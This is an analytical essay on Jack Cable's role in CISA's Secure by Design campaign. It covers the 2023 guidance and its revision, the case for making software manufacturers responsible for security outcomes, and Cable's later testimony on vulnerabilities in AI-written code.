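# Jack Cable and CISA's Secure by Design Initiative

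## Who Jack Cable is and what he did at CISA

Secure by Design is a campaign to make software companies, rather than users, responsible for the safety of their products. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began it in April 2023 and relied on persuasion through published guidance, public argument and, from May 2024, a voluntary pledge for companies to sign. Jack Cable, a security researcher then in his early twenties, was one of a handful of advisers who ran the campaign. He has stated under oath that he created the pledge. He left the agency in January 2025 and has since applied the campaign's argument to code written by AI.

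### Flaws, patches and an agency with few powers

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that lets someone do what its makers never meant to allow. Cable found his first one by accident in high school. He recalled in Intel's *Inside CISA*, an interview from autumn 2024, that he was poking around a cryptocurrency website when he noticed he could send another user a negative amount of money, which would take money out of that person's account. Developers fix a flaw like this with a patch, a corrected piece of software. On a website, only the owner has to install the patch. When customers run the product themselves, the manufacturer can only release the patch, and every customer has to install it before an attacker exploits the flaw.

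Many vulnerabilities repeat the same mistakes. A vulnerability class is a family of flaws with one root cause, such as SQL injection. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, say into a search box, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL that makes the database reveal or delete its records. Sending the command and the visitor's text separately prevents this, because the database then never treats the text as a command. A manufacturer that does this throughout its code prevents nearly the whole class, whereas a patch fixes a single instance.

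Developers have known about SQL injection since the late 1990s and about the common defences since the early 2000s, according to SC Media's *CISA's Secure by Design Principles, Pledge, and Progress* (2025), the introduction to a podcast with Cable. Even so, the first three months of 2025 brought several hundred new CVE records for SQL injection and for cross-site scripting, a comparable flaw in web pages. (A CVE record identifies one publicly known vulnerability.)

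CISA can direct federal agencies to patch such flaws in their software. Congress created the agency in 2018 to defend civilian federal agencies and help protect critical infrastructure, including banks, hospitals and school systems. It mostly has no "concrete authorities" over private companies, as Cable put it to Intel's interviewer, and works with them voluntarily. So the Secure by Design guidance did not legally bind any software manufacturer, the campaign's term for a company that makes and ships software.

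The policy behind the campaign came from the Biden administration. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy*, released on 2 March 2023, argued that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks" and that the burden should move to the organisations best placed to reduce those risks. It said that small businesses and local governments have limited resources, and that one person's outdated password or careless click should not have consequences for national security.

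The administration also wanted Congress to make manufacturers legally liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions, and to stop powerful manufacturers from disclaiming all liability in their contracts. CISA could not make those changes by itself, so it took up the part of the strategy that needed no new law. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, later described Secure by Design as an attempt to shift the burden through voluntary measures rather than regulation.

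### From bug bounties to the Senate

The cryptocurrency site that Cable stumbled into ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. He collected his payment and taught himself more. At 16 he was invited to take part in Hack the Pentagon, the first time the US military asked hackers to test its systems. He later won a similar contest, Hack the Air Force, and went to work for the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service. By the time he became a congressional staffer, he had found more than 350 vulnerabilities in organisations including Google, Facebook, Uber and the Department of Defense, according to his fellowship biography, TechCongress' *Jack Cable*.

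CISA first hired Cable as a technical adviser on election security. He built Crossfeed, a pilot project that scanned election systems across the country for weaknesses ahead of the 2020 vote. He also earned a computer science degree at Stanford, and has pointed out that he could have graduated without taking a security course. He worked as a security architect at the consultancy Krebs Stamos Group, then joined the staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee through a fellowship that places technologists in Congress.

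In the Senate, he was the principal author of the Securing Open Source Software Act, according to All Things Open's conference biography *Jack Cable*. Anyone may read, reuse and change open source code, and commercial products contain a great deal of it. The bill would require CISA to develop a framework for assessing the risks of the federal government's reliance on such code. Its sponsors were responding to a flaw that researchers found in late 2021 in Log4j, a popular open source component. CISA estimated that the flaw affected millions of devices. The Record's *Lawmakers advance cyber bills aimed at open-source, satellite vulnerabilities* reported that the Senate committee passed the bill in March 2023 and the House committee later advanced a companion bill.

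Cable has explained that he moved into policy because a government can spread a good practice across many companies, while a researcher who reports a flaw helps one company at a time. By April 2023 he was back at CISA as a senior technical adviser.

That month he and two colleagues wrote a post for CISA's blog, "CISA's Cyber Experts Talk Shop on the Need for Safer Tech", which drew on his years of searching large companies' products for vulnerabilities. In his experience, most attacks and vulnerabilities come from classes of flaw that manufacturers could readily prevent with decades-old techniques, and have little to do with sophisticated adversaries.

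A bug hunter's record is good evidence that products contain flaws a teenager could find. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the flaws that researchers report may not be the ones that criminals and spies use.

In his exit interview with CyberScoop, *A CISA secure-by-design guru makes the case for the future*, Cable pointed to Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking groups that had broken into US telecommunications companies and infrastructure networks. He said such campaigns all too often exploit relatively simple flaws in routers and similar devices, and that manufacturers have known for decades how to prevent most of these flaws.

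He went further at a congressional hearing in May 2025, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Innovation Nation* (2025). He wrote that the "vast majority" of cyber attacks exploit either a preventable vulnerability or an insecure default setting, such as a temporary password that nobody changes. He gave no percentage and cited only a Harvard Business Review article about ransomware. The claim is plausible, and the Chinese campaigns are serious examples of it, but Cable has offered little evidence for the proportion.

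Cable's past as a hacker also shows in his policy interests. He said in ISC2's *CISA Wants Customers to Shift Cyber Burden to Suppliers* (2023) that he was particularly interested in vulnerability disclosure policies, the rules a company publishes for accepting reports of security flaws from outsiders. He wanted these policies to promise researchers protection from legal action and let them discuss their findings publicly.

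### Who did what

It is hard to determine how much credit each person deserves for Secure by Design. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, the founding document, was published on 13 April 2023. Its title page lists ten agencies, CISA and nine US and foreign partners, but no individuals. The October revision follows the same practice, and in the copy on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website, "we" refers to "the authoring organizations".

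The blog post comes closest to identifying who wrote the guide. In it, a week after the guide appeared, the three advisers wrote that "we developed three principles" for manufacturers. A company should take responsibility for its customers' security outcomes, be open about its failures as well as its methods, and have its top executives lead its security work. The advisers introduced themselves by first name and career. Bob is Bob Lord, a former security chief at Yahoo, and Jack is Cable. Grant, who had designed security-critical infrastructure at a large technology manufacturer, is almost certainly Grant Dasher, who was chief architect of Google Cloud's identity and access system before he came to CISA, according to his biography on the conference site Sched.

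That "we" is too vague to credit the principles to three men, because CISA's director, Jen Easterly, had already presented a version in public. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA Director Calls Out Industry Using Consumers as Cyber 'Crash Test Dummies'* (2023) reported that she and Eric Goldstein, the agency's head of cybersecurity, had warned in Foreign Affairs on 1 February that the incentives to develop and sell technology had eclipsed customer safety. On 27 February, Easterly listed three principles of her own in *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed* (2023), a speech at Carnegie Mellon University.

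The speech and the blog post describe ownership of customers' security outcomes and "radical transparency" in nearly the same words. The leadership principle changed more. Easterly asked company leaders to focus on safe products and publish a roadmap for building them, while the advisers asked for an organisational structure that would achieve the goals and moved the roadmap to their closing appeal.

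Easterly did not claim the list as hers either, introducing it as something "we're working to lay out" at CISA. Her advisers may have drafted that passage, or she may have given them the outline; neither text shows which. It is safest to describe the list as joint work within the agency, under way before the end of February 2023, that Easterly presented to the public.

Reporters gave Lord the larger part in running the campaign. He had been the Democratic National Committee's first chief security officer, joined CISA in 2022 and quickly took charge of Secure by Design, according to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind 'Secure by Design' resign*. Lauren Zabierek, a former Air Force intelligence officer who had directed a cybersecurity project at Harvard, arrived in 2023. Cybersecurity Dive named Lord and Zabierek as the programme's leaders and Cable as its "third senior adviser".

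Lord and Cable presented CISA's plan at the 2023 Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, where they compared software makers with the car companies in Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (TechTarget, 2023). That December, all three advisers discussed the campaign's open research questions in a podcast, *Three CISA Senior Advisers on Secure by Design* (Rosenzweig, Cable and colleagues, 2023).

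When Cable left, CyberScoop called him "one of the chief architects" of the campaign. Three months later it used the same phrase for Lord and Zabierek, so the description applies to at least three people and gives little indication of how much Cable contributed. In his farewell message, Lord wrote that Secure by Design "was never a solo effort" and credited hundreds of people across CISA, other governments, software companies and open source projects.

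Cable's claim to individual credit is strongest for the pledge. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security under oath that he had "helped lead" the work on Secure by Design and had "created" the pledge. The difference in wording probably reflects a real difference in his role, though this is his own account. He has also said that when CISA first took a draft to the companies, they replied that it would get no traction, and the agency then reworked it with their help. It is therefore safer to credit Cable with the pledge's existence than with its final wording.

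### Open source work, and after CISA

Cable's other area at CISA was open source security. He wrote the agency's Open Source Software Security Roadmap and worked with an industry foundation on security practices for package repositories, the sites where developers download open source components. At a two-day summit in March 2024, CISA put him on a panel with Aeva Black, the head of its open source security section, so he shares credit for this work too.

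At that summit, participants rehearsed their response to a vulnerability in a fictional package. About a month later, a real backdoor, a deliberately hidden way in, was discovered in an open source tool called XZ. Cable told Intel that the exercise had somewhat resembled the XZ incident, and that CISA used the contacts it had made at the summit to share information as events unfolded.

Cable left CISA at age 24, in the last days of the Biden administration, and said he would start a company to help others write more secure code. He founded that company, Corridor, with Ashwin Ramaswami, and it sells safeguards for AI coding tools. Since then, he has spoken about the security of AI-written code both as a former official and as someone with a product to sell.

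Lord and Zabierek resigned in April 2025 under the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer, and the next month Cable told Congress that CISA had "lost its very best". On 28 October 2026, Cable and Ramaswami (2026) announced in *Corridor is Joining Cognition* that their company was becoming part of Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, and that they would work on Cognition's security product. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that Lord and Zabierek had started their own software safety organisation. By then, according to Geller (2026) in *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA*, CISA's top post had been vacant for all of President Trump's second term, and his second nominee for it faced uncertain prospects in the Senate.

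## The 2023 principles and their revision

In its Secure by Design guide, CISA turned the White House's argument about who should bear cyber risk into advice for software manufacturers. CISA and nine partner agencies published the first edition on 13 April 2023, and a larger group published the second on 16 October. The three principles stayed the same, but the second edition has far more detail on how a company can follow them and show that it has. Wheeler (2023) compared the two editions in *Secure by Design*, written for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. He counted 14 pages in the first and 36 in the second, and attributed only some of the growth to formatting.

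### Secure by design and secure by default

In both editions, the agencies define a secure by design product as one that "reasonably protects" against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The word "reasonably" reflects the agencies' expectation that such products would still have vulnerabilities. They wanted the manufacturer to identify the threats a product will face (a threat model) and plan protections against them before development starts.

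A secure by default product resists the most common attacks out of the box, without extra work or charge for the customer. If the customer chooses a less safe setting, the product should make the added risk obvious.

If a booking system keeps its records in a database, its developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from the text visitors enter. This protection is part of the design because the developers build it into the code and customers have no practical way to add it later.

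The manufacturer can also make the booking system's administrator set a strong password during installation, instead of shipping every copy with the same password. It can ship the system with multifactor authentication (MFA) turned on, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. These are defaults, which the customer can see and change. A product needs both kinds of protection, because MFA on the administrator's account does not fix an SQL injection flaw in the public search box, and parameterised queries do not stop an intruder who guesses the administrator's password.

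In April 2023, the agencies presented "secure by design" and "secure by default" as parallel terms, including in the guide's title. In October, CISA and its partners stated that "secure by default is a form of secure by design" and dropped "default" from the title. The change is sensible, since choosing a product's initial settings is part of designing it. But "secure by design" now has a broad meaning that includes defaults and a narrow one that excludes them.

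The October text is also less strict about old code. Programs in languages such as C and C++ can read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers exploit this. Memory safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go largely prevent such errors. In April, the agencies wrote that partial protections for older programs, such as randomising where data sits in memory, were "insufficient to be viewed as secure-by-design". In October, they removed that statement and called such measures potentially helpful in the shorter term, but still urged manufacturers to switch to memory safe languages where they could.

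### The three principles

The agencies' first principle is that manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. Manufacturers should consider how a product's resistance to attack, security features and default settings affect customers in practice. The agencies complained of manufacturers that fix one input-validation flaw without applying the fix to the rest of the code, instead of removing the whole class of vulnerability.

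The ownership principle also covers pricing. The agencies wanted manufacturers to include security logs, which investigators need after an attack, and single sign-on (SSO) in the basic product. SSO lets employees use one company account for many products, and some manufacturers charge more for it. Manufacturers had argued that few customers request such features and that the features cost money to maintain. The agencies replied that every feature costs money to maintain, and that few manufacturers charge extra for keeping a product available. The agencies had called security "closer to the standard every customer should expect" in April, and they changed this to a "right" in October.

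After a breach, some manufacturers point out that the victim had not switched on a particular feature. The agencies also asked these manufacturers to explain whether the feature would have prevented the attack and, if so, to consider switching it on for everyone at no charge.

The second principle, "radical transparency and accountability", means publishing information that most software companies keep to themselves, such as the share of customers who use MFA, the share who run the latest version, and a list of the components inside each product. A company whose development systems are attacked should disclose the attack and what the company changed afterwards. It should also publish complete CVE records for its vulnerabilities, each with a CWE entry, so that outsiders can see whether the same type of weakness keeps returning.

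Both editions warn against treating a high number of CVE records as a bad sign. A company that tests its code thoroughly and invites outside reports will find more vulnerabilities than one that does neither. The agencies added in October that a manufacturer's count may rise at first as it adopts their advice and finds old flaws. They suggested that manufacturers instead publish an analysis of past vulnerabilities, with the root cause of each pattern and the steps taken to remove it. The warning is sound, but careless development also produces many CVE records, so a buyer can learn little from the number.

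The agencies anticipated the objection that so much disclosure would give attackers a roadmap. They answered that "overwhelming evidence" shows attackers succeed without one, but cited none. Their better argument is that defenders gain more than attackers, because small manufacturers can learn from the methods of large ones and buyers can compare products on security as well as price.

The third principle is leadership from the top. Senior executives decide where a company's money and staff go, so the agencies wanted an executive with power over product investment to take personal charge of customer security. They said the board should receive regular reports on the security of the company's products as well as its own networks. Promotions and bonuses should reward work that makes customers safer, and a listed company should describe its programme in its annual report.

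Some readers had wondered whether a company that followed the other two principles also needed the one on leadership by upper managers. The agencies replied by quoting the quality expert J. M. Juran, who wrote that upper managers had personally guided the effort in companies known for quality, and added, "I am not aware of any exceptions." His experience came from other industries, and the agencies did not compare software companies with and without such leadership.

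### From hardening guides to loosening guides

Many manufacturers ship a product with convenient but risky settings and publish a hardening guide, which contains instructions for making the product safer after purchase. The October edition lists many problems with these guides. Some guides are hard to find, require the customer to write software, or assume security expertise that the reader lacks. Others come from engineers who do not know how attackers work, so the instructions fail even when customers follow them exactly. Every customer also has to repeat the same work.

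The agencies proposed that products instead arrive with their safe settings on. A "loosening guide" would list the settings a customer might want to relax and explain the risk of each change in plain language. The customer's senior executives could then weigh that risk against the business need.

The agencies told manufacturers to put security ahead of compatibility with older systems, even when an update would break something. Suppose a file server can use a network protocol from the 1990s that attackers now know how to exploit. If the manufacturer leaves the protocol on and recommends turning it off in a hardening guide, a customer who never opens the guide is exposed. If the manufacturer instead turns the protocol off and provides a loosening guide that explains how to turn it on, the same customer is protected. An old scanner in the office may stop working, but the agencies accepted that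 tradeoff.

The agencies' objection that a hardening guide can be "a roadmap for adversaries" is hard to reconcile with their case for transparency, because they dismissed the same fear when manufacturers raised it about disclosure. One possible distinction, which the agencies did not draw, is that a hardening guide describes weaknesses in every copy of the product whose owner has not yet acted, while a loosening guide describes weaknesses only in copies whose owners chose them.

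The agencies asked manufacturers to shorten hardening guides gradually, with each new version, and to supply scripts that apply the settings automatically. In both editions, they also asked that products keep prompting administrators who have not set up MFA. The October edition extends these warnings to other unsafe settings, such as outdated protocols, and compares them to the chime a car makes until the driver buckles up.

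Loosening guides remained largely an idea. The agencies named no product that had one, and two months after the revision CISA was still asking the public for examples of "something closer to" one. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), Cable's former colleagues Zabierek and Lord still objected to reliance on hardening guides. They wrote that advice to apply the guides and install updates faster is not wrong, but makes customers work ever harder to deal with the consequences of other people's defects.

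### What changed in October

Between the two editions, CISA went on what Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* called a listening tour. Hundreds of individuals, companies and trade associations sent comments, most often asking for more detail on the three principles. CISA and its partners responded with 37 numbered steps, 18 for ownership, 13 for transparency and six for leadership. Many of the steps would produce what the agencies call artifacts, which outsiders can examine, such as a published threat model or a plan for moving to memory-safe languages.

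The agencies set no threshold that a company had to meet. They wrote that no single artifact proves a company's commitment, and that few companies could produce every artifact at the start. The closest thing to a firm test was already in the April edition, and it concerned the manufacturer's internal security rather than its products. Under that test, a manufacturer that fails CISA's baseline security goals, for instance by not requiring phishing-resistant MFA for all its employees, "cannot be seen as delivering secure by design products".

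In October, the agencies also distinguished more clearly between effort and outcome. In April, they had suggested that executives would want to measure how well their investments worked in customers' hands, but only in a sub-point about leadership. In October, they made this part of the principle on ownership and told manufacturers not to judge themselves solely on effort and spending. The number of developers a company has trained, for example, is a measure of effort. To learn about outcomes, the company has to observe whether customers set up the product correctly and whether its protections resist real attacks. The agencies recommended field tests, including staged attacks with a customer's cooperation, and wanted manufacturers to publish anonymised results.

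Their own list only partly meets this standard. Figures on MFA use or patching describe what happens to customers, but a named executive, a roadmap or a statement that the company follows a recognised development framework mostly shows that the company is making an effort.

The October edition also introduced the phrase "secure by demand". In April, the agencies had already advised customers to assess a product's security before buying it and to have a senior executive approve any risk they accepted. In October they argued that if enough buyers asked manufacturers hard questions and pressed them to publish their answers, manufacturers would have to compete on security. They pointed to a list of questions that CISA had written for schools buying technology.

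The agencies admitted that smaller manufacturers "may struggle to implement many of these suggestions" and hoped better tools would narrow the gap, but they did not offer a shorter list for small companies. Wheeler concluded that the guide was really for large manufacturers. He also thought parts of it were a poor fit for open source software, especially where users pay the developers nothing. Some points, he thought, made sense only for finished products, not for components that other developers build into theirs.

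The last major addition was a statement that the guide applies to manufacturers of AI systems and models. The agencies said that some practices might need changes for AI, but that the three principles apply to all AI systems. They also wanted the published list of a product's components to cover the data and models used in machine learning.

CISA officials Lai and Spring gave the reasoning in a post on the agency's blog, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They wrote that AI is a type of software and that attackers can break into an AI system through ordinary flaws in the programs around the model. They acknowledged that some attacks are specific to AI, such as inputs crafted to make a model misread an image. But an attacker can also change a model's output by taking over the computer that runs it, so Lai and Spring gave priority to securing the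 rest of the system.

This is a good argument for applying familiar protections first, but the October edition leaves open which practices AI developers should change. The statement is about AI systems as products and does not address the code that AI tools write for other products, which Cable focused on after he left CISA.

### Eighteen agencies, thirteen countries

News reports and commentaries give different numbers of partners for the guide because writers differ on whether to count agencies, countries or governments, and on whether to include CISA.

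| What is counted | April 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies, including CISA | 10 | 18 |
| CISA's partner agencies | 9 | 17 |
| Countries, including the United States | 7 | 13 |

Three of the ten agencies that signed in April were American: CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI. New Zealand had two, and Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands had one each. CISA's advisers said at the time that ten signatories was a record for the agency.

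CISA named eight new signatories in its October press release. Two were Japanese agencies, and the Czech Republic, Israel, Norway, Singapore and South Korea had one each. The eighth was a network of government incident response teams from 21 countries, run by the Organization of American States. It signed as one body, so it counts as one agency and its members' countries are not added to the country total.

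This explains most of the conflicting figures. Wheeler gave ten authors for the April version and 17 for the October revision, probably because he included CISA in only one total. Axios reported that CISA had worked with "13 other governments". Only 12 other countries took part, so its reporter either treated the American network as a government or counted the United States twice.

Among the partner agencies, South Korea's planned a Korean version of the guide, and Israel's said it would encourage Israeli manufacturers to adopt the guide's advice.

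### A call for comments, but no third edition

CISA intended to revise the guide again. On 20 December 2023, it published the *Request for Information on “Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk”* in the Federal Register, with comments due two months later. CISA said the responses would help shape its plans, "including updates to our joint seal Secure by Design whitepaper".

The questions covered 13 topics. The agencies had written in the guide that secure development may cost more at first but lowers the cost of maintenance and patching in the long term. CISA now asked how large the costs were and how much of them manufacturers passed on to customers. It also asked how buyers could measure a product's security, which they would need to do for secure by demand to work, and requested examples of small companies that had reduced vulnerabilities. One reply, from OpenSSF (2024), urged CISA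 to make secure by design a standard practice in software development.

CISA did not publish a third edition. In May 2025, its *Secure by Design* web page still offered the 2023 white paper and listed the agency's later work as separate guides, including one for buyers titled "Secure by Demand".

CISA's document on bad practices in product security is separate from the 2023 principles, though it is easy to mistake for a revision of them. CISA (2024) sought comments on a draft, and CISA (2025) issued a second version that took account of 78 responses.

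The October 2023 edition therefore remains the latest statement of the principles, and CISA still uses its ideas. In an August 2026 review of vulnerabilities, the agency again urged software producers to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes and buyers to make security a condition of their contracts, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026).

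## Should manufacturers own security outcomes?

The argument that manufacturers should own security outcomes rests on four claims, and Cable and CISA have much better evidence for some than for others. The first is that most attacks exploit familiar classes of vulnerability or unsafe default settings. The second is that manufacturers have long known how to prevent these problems throughout a product. The third is that one repair by the manufacturer protects every customer, while many customers lack the money and skill to protect themselves. The fourth is that buyers do not reward safer products enough to make manufacturers do this work unprompted.

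### Familiar flaws and known remedies

In May 2025, Cable gave the House Committee on Homeland Security little evidence for his claim about attacks, which he applied to the "vast majority" of them in writing and to "most" when he spoke. He presented better evidence a year later in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026), a talk to software engineers. He showed a ranking by MITRE, the nonprofit organisation that runs the CVE programme, of the classes of flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, which lists flaws that attackers have used in practice. Developers had understood nearly all the leading classes for decades. Buffer overflows, which memory safe languages prevent, ranked second. This partly addresses the worry that bug hunters report different flaws from the ones that criminals and spies use.

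The catalogue, though, gives each flaw one entry, whether attackers used it once or against thousands of companies. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not need a flaw. So the ranking is good evidence that most exploited flaws are familiar, but weaker evidence that manufacturers could prevent most attacks.

Industry-wide data on root causes are too incomplete to determine the proportion. Cable in effect admitted this to Congress when he called CVE records essential for tracking root causes and urged all companies to make theirs complete, accurate and timely.

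The evidence that manufacturers can prevent flaws at scale is strongest for memory errors. In his talk, Cable cited estimates that memory safe languages could prevent 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities in products written in languages such as C and C++. Google wrote more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in memory safe languages, without rewriting the whole system. According to the notes published with Cable's talk, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's reported serious vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022. Google warned that this correlation does not prove the languages caused the fall. The falling share could also partly reflect a rise in other flaws.

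Mistakes about who may see what are harder to prevent. Suppose the booking system serves several clinics, and a receptionist should see only her own clinic's patients. A query that returns every clinic's patients can be well formed, and parameterised queries don't stop it. The developer has to know the clinics' rules. Cable told the engineers that authorisation flaws like this require an in-depth understanding of a company's business. His claim that manufacturers have known the remedies for decades is true of SQL injection and buffer overflows, but much less true of authorisation flaws.

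### Who pays for a flaw

CISA and its partners wrote in October 2023 that customers have to apply patches at their own expense, and that small and medium-sized organisations are short of expertise, funding and time. But security work by a relatively small number of manufacturers benefits all their customers at once.

Representative Vince Fong raised the same problem at a House subcommittee hearing on AI security. He worried that a rural hospital or water district might receive the same list of flaws as a technology company and have no realistic way to keep up (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). His concern applies mainly to software that customers run themselves.

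An example with invented numbers shows how the work is divided between a manufacturer and its customers. Suppose 10,000 customers run the booking system on their own computers, and a researcher finds an SQL injection flaw in it. The manufacturer spends 100 hours writing and testing a patch, and each customer spends two hours installing it. The manufacturer could have prevented the flaw by spending 3,000 hours before release redesigning how the program builds its database queries.

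| Illustrative hours of work | Manufacturer | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one flaw | 100 | 20,000 | 20,100 |
| Redesign before release | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

The redesign saves 17,100 hours overall but costs the manufacturer an extra 2,900. If the manufacturer counts only its own time, it has to expect 30 such flaws before the redesign pays for itself. For everyone together, one flaw is enough. (If the product is already in use, customers have to install the redesigned version too, so the saving starts with the second flaw.)

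These numbers don't include break-ins at customers who install the patch late. Those customers usually bear most of the loss. Mark Green, the House committee's chairman in May 2025, cited an IBM estimate that the average data breach in 2024 cost nearly $4.9 million.

In principle, customers could pay the manufacturer to do the redesign. At $100 an hour, the extra work costs $290,000, or $29 per customer, and saves each customer $200 of labour. But buyers cannot easily see how a program builds its queries, so a rival can skip the redesign, call its product secure and charge $29 less.

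This is a good reason to think the market rewards security too little, and it explains why the agencies wanted manufacturers to publish so much. However, it is an argument from incentives rather than a measurement. Some buyers do push for more security, though a small clinic has much less leverage than a bank like JPMorgan Chase. In April 2025, JPMorgan's security chief published a letter urging the bank's software suppliers to put security first, which Cable presented to Congress as an example of secure by demand.

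### Cost and innovation

CISA and its partners asked manufacturers to put security ahead of new features and speed to market, though they conceded that secure development may cost more at first. A start-up could reasonably object that a product that is slower and more expensive to develop may fail before its security benefits anyone.

Cable told Congress in 2025 that CISA often heard concerns about innovation, but that as someone building his own company, he saw no necessary tradeoff between innovation and security. He said the decisions that make a product more secure also produce better code that costs less to maintain. He gave no measurements to support this, and his company was only months old.

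His reply is also in some tension with the claim that the market rewards security too little. If safer design reliably saved manufacturers money, they would need little urging. Both claims can be true if manufacturers pay for safer design before release and save money only years later, or if the savings are small. In the booking system example, the redesign takes 3,000 hours and saves the manufacturer 100 hours for each flaw it prevents, so it is not justified unless the manufacturer expects many more flaws.

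The objection is weaker for new code. A company that uses a memory-safe language for its next component, as Google did with Android, can spread the cost over years and keep releasing features. A small company with a large, old program in C has a much harder choice.

### Products that customers control

Manufacturers do not run most of their customers' networks. Customers choose settings, connect old equipment and postpone upgrades. CISA and its partners acknowledged that a significant number of customers will not keep their systems current, some because they fear an upgrade will break something. Since even secure by design products will have some vulnerabilities, owning security outcomes cannot mean guaranteeing that no customer will suffer a breach.

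On a more workable reading, manufacturers are responsible for what they control and for customer behaviour they can foresee. If many customers avoid upgrades, the manufacturer should find out why and make upgrading easier. Jeanette Manfra of Google Cloud described a similar approach to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Cloud companies have traditionally divided security tasks with their customers, which is called shared responsibility. She wrote that Google's "Shared Fate" model goes further because the company works closely with customers to get good results.

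Suppose a clinic refuses an upgrade because it would disconnect an old label printer. If the manufacturer knew that many clinics had such printers and offered them no way to upgrade safely, it deserves much of the blame for a later break-in. If it supplied a compatible version at no charge and warned the clinic repeatedly, the clinic deserves more of the blame.

The agencies suggested that a product could disable some key features until an administrator turns on MFA. This would protect customers who ignore warnings, but it would give the manufacturer more power over how a customer such as a clinic operates, and losing those features at the wrong moment could harm patients. A manufacturer that disables features this way needs to provide an emergency override.

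### Ownership without liability

CISA's guidance is voluntary, so the manufacturer in the booking system example faces no penalty for skipping the 2,900 extra hours of work. CISA has to rely on conscience, reputation and pressure from buyers. This is the most serious weakness in its approach, although the agency had few other options.

Legal liability would change manufacturers' incentives by making them pay for some of their customers' losses. The White House's 2023 strategy paired this idea with a safe harbour to protect companies that develop software securely. Courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable care, and whether a manufacturer's flaw or a customer's late patching caused the damage. Congress had not passed such a law when the Biden administration left office.

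The European Union chose to regulate manufacturers through its Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024. JD Supra's *Recent Inquiry from Senate Intelligence Committee Chair Puts Spotlight on Security Concerns* noted that the act covers certain hardware and software, including some open source material. Under the adopted text, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The main requirements, including secure default settings, apply from 11 December 2027, and the most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators can act before anyone suffers the loss that a liability claim normally requires. As of December 2026, it is too early to know whether the act has made products safer.

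Cable wanted the government to use its power as a buyer, and did not ask for a liability law in his opening statement to Congress in either 2025 or 2026. In 2025, he complained that federal purchasing rules focus on how a supplier protects its own network, and compared this to checking that a factory has locked its doors without testing what it makes. He called CISA's self-attestation form, on which suppliers declared that they followed secure development practices, a good starting point, but wanted Congress and the administration to add measures of the product's security, drawn from the pledge and from CISA's list of bad practices.

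Procurement could work well where the government is a large customer. If a contract worth several million dollars depends on redesigning the booking system, the extra $290,000 is easy to justify, and the manufacturer's other customers get the safer product too. But procurement rules do little about products the government does not buy, and they can take years to write. According to JD Supra, in December 2025 officials were still resolving issues with draft contract clauses meant to carry out President Biden's 2021 executive order on secure software.

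Some members of Congress want binding rules for AI. At the June 2026 hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez argued that AI companies, not consumers, should bear the burden of proving their systems are safe. Her argument is close to CISA's reasoning about software, but she concluded that Congress should impose legal requirements and stop relying on voluntary pledges. At the same hearing, Cable welcomed the White House's decision to make a new vetting scheme for advanced AI models voluntary. He thought wide access to the models would help defenders more than attackers.

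### Code written by AI

In May 2025, Cable was mainly concerned with coding assistants. He told Congress that they introduce the same vulnerabilities developers have known about for decades. He said an assistant would eventually put a severe flaw into critical software and an attacker would exploit it. He urged companies to adopt tools that stop assistants from writing vulnerable code, and asked Congress to support research.

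By 4 June 2026, when Cable testified again, coding agents could produce large changes with little supervision. He now said that agents write more secure code per line than people do, but he worried about the volume of code. If agents made half as many mistakes per line but the amount of code grew 14-fold, there would be seven times as many flaws. He concluded that developers have to prevent whole classes of vulnerabilities as the code is written, because nobody can patch that many flaws one at a time.

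He gave most of his figures in his opening statements:

| Cable's figure | Hearing | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The best models write vulnerable code 30–40% of the time | 2025 | BaxBench and another academic study |
| The best models introduce vulnerabilities about a third of the time | 2026 | Academic benchmarks |
| 14 times more code committed in 2026 than in 2025 | 2026 | GitHub |
| AI generates 75% of Google's new code | 2026 | Google |
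| Developers had fixed 6% of 1,500 flaws found with the Mythos model | 2026 | Anthropic |
| 13% of code changes by agents contain vulnerabilities | 2026 | Corridor, his company |
| Security guidance at the planning stage cuts vulnerabilities by 60% | 2026 | Corridor, his company |

Cable gave the same 2025 figure in his written and spoken statements, and cited the two studies in the written one. BaxBench, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich and UC Berkeley, tests models on server-side programming tasks. A few weeks after the 2026 hearing, Cable put its results at 20% to 40%. According to the notes published with his talk, the rate depends on how a tester words the security instructions, and it is not the chance that any given piece of AI-written code is vulnerable.

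The 2026 figures come from Hendrix's transcript of the spoken testimony. In that testimony, Cable gave no source for the claim that agents write safer code per line than people. The benchmark results cannot support it, because a failure rate for models does not show how often people fail. GitHub's figure must be a projection or a current rate, since half of 2026 was still to come. Anthropic's figure fits Cable's view that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them, though some of the flaws may have been too recent for anyone to have fixed.

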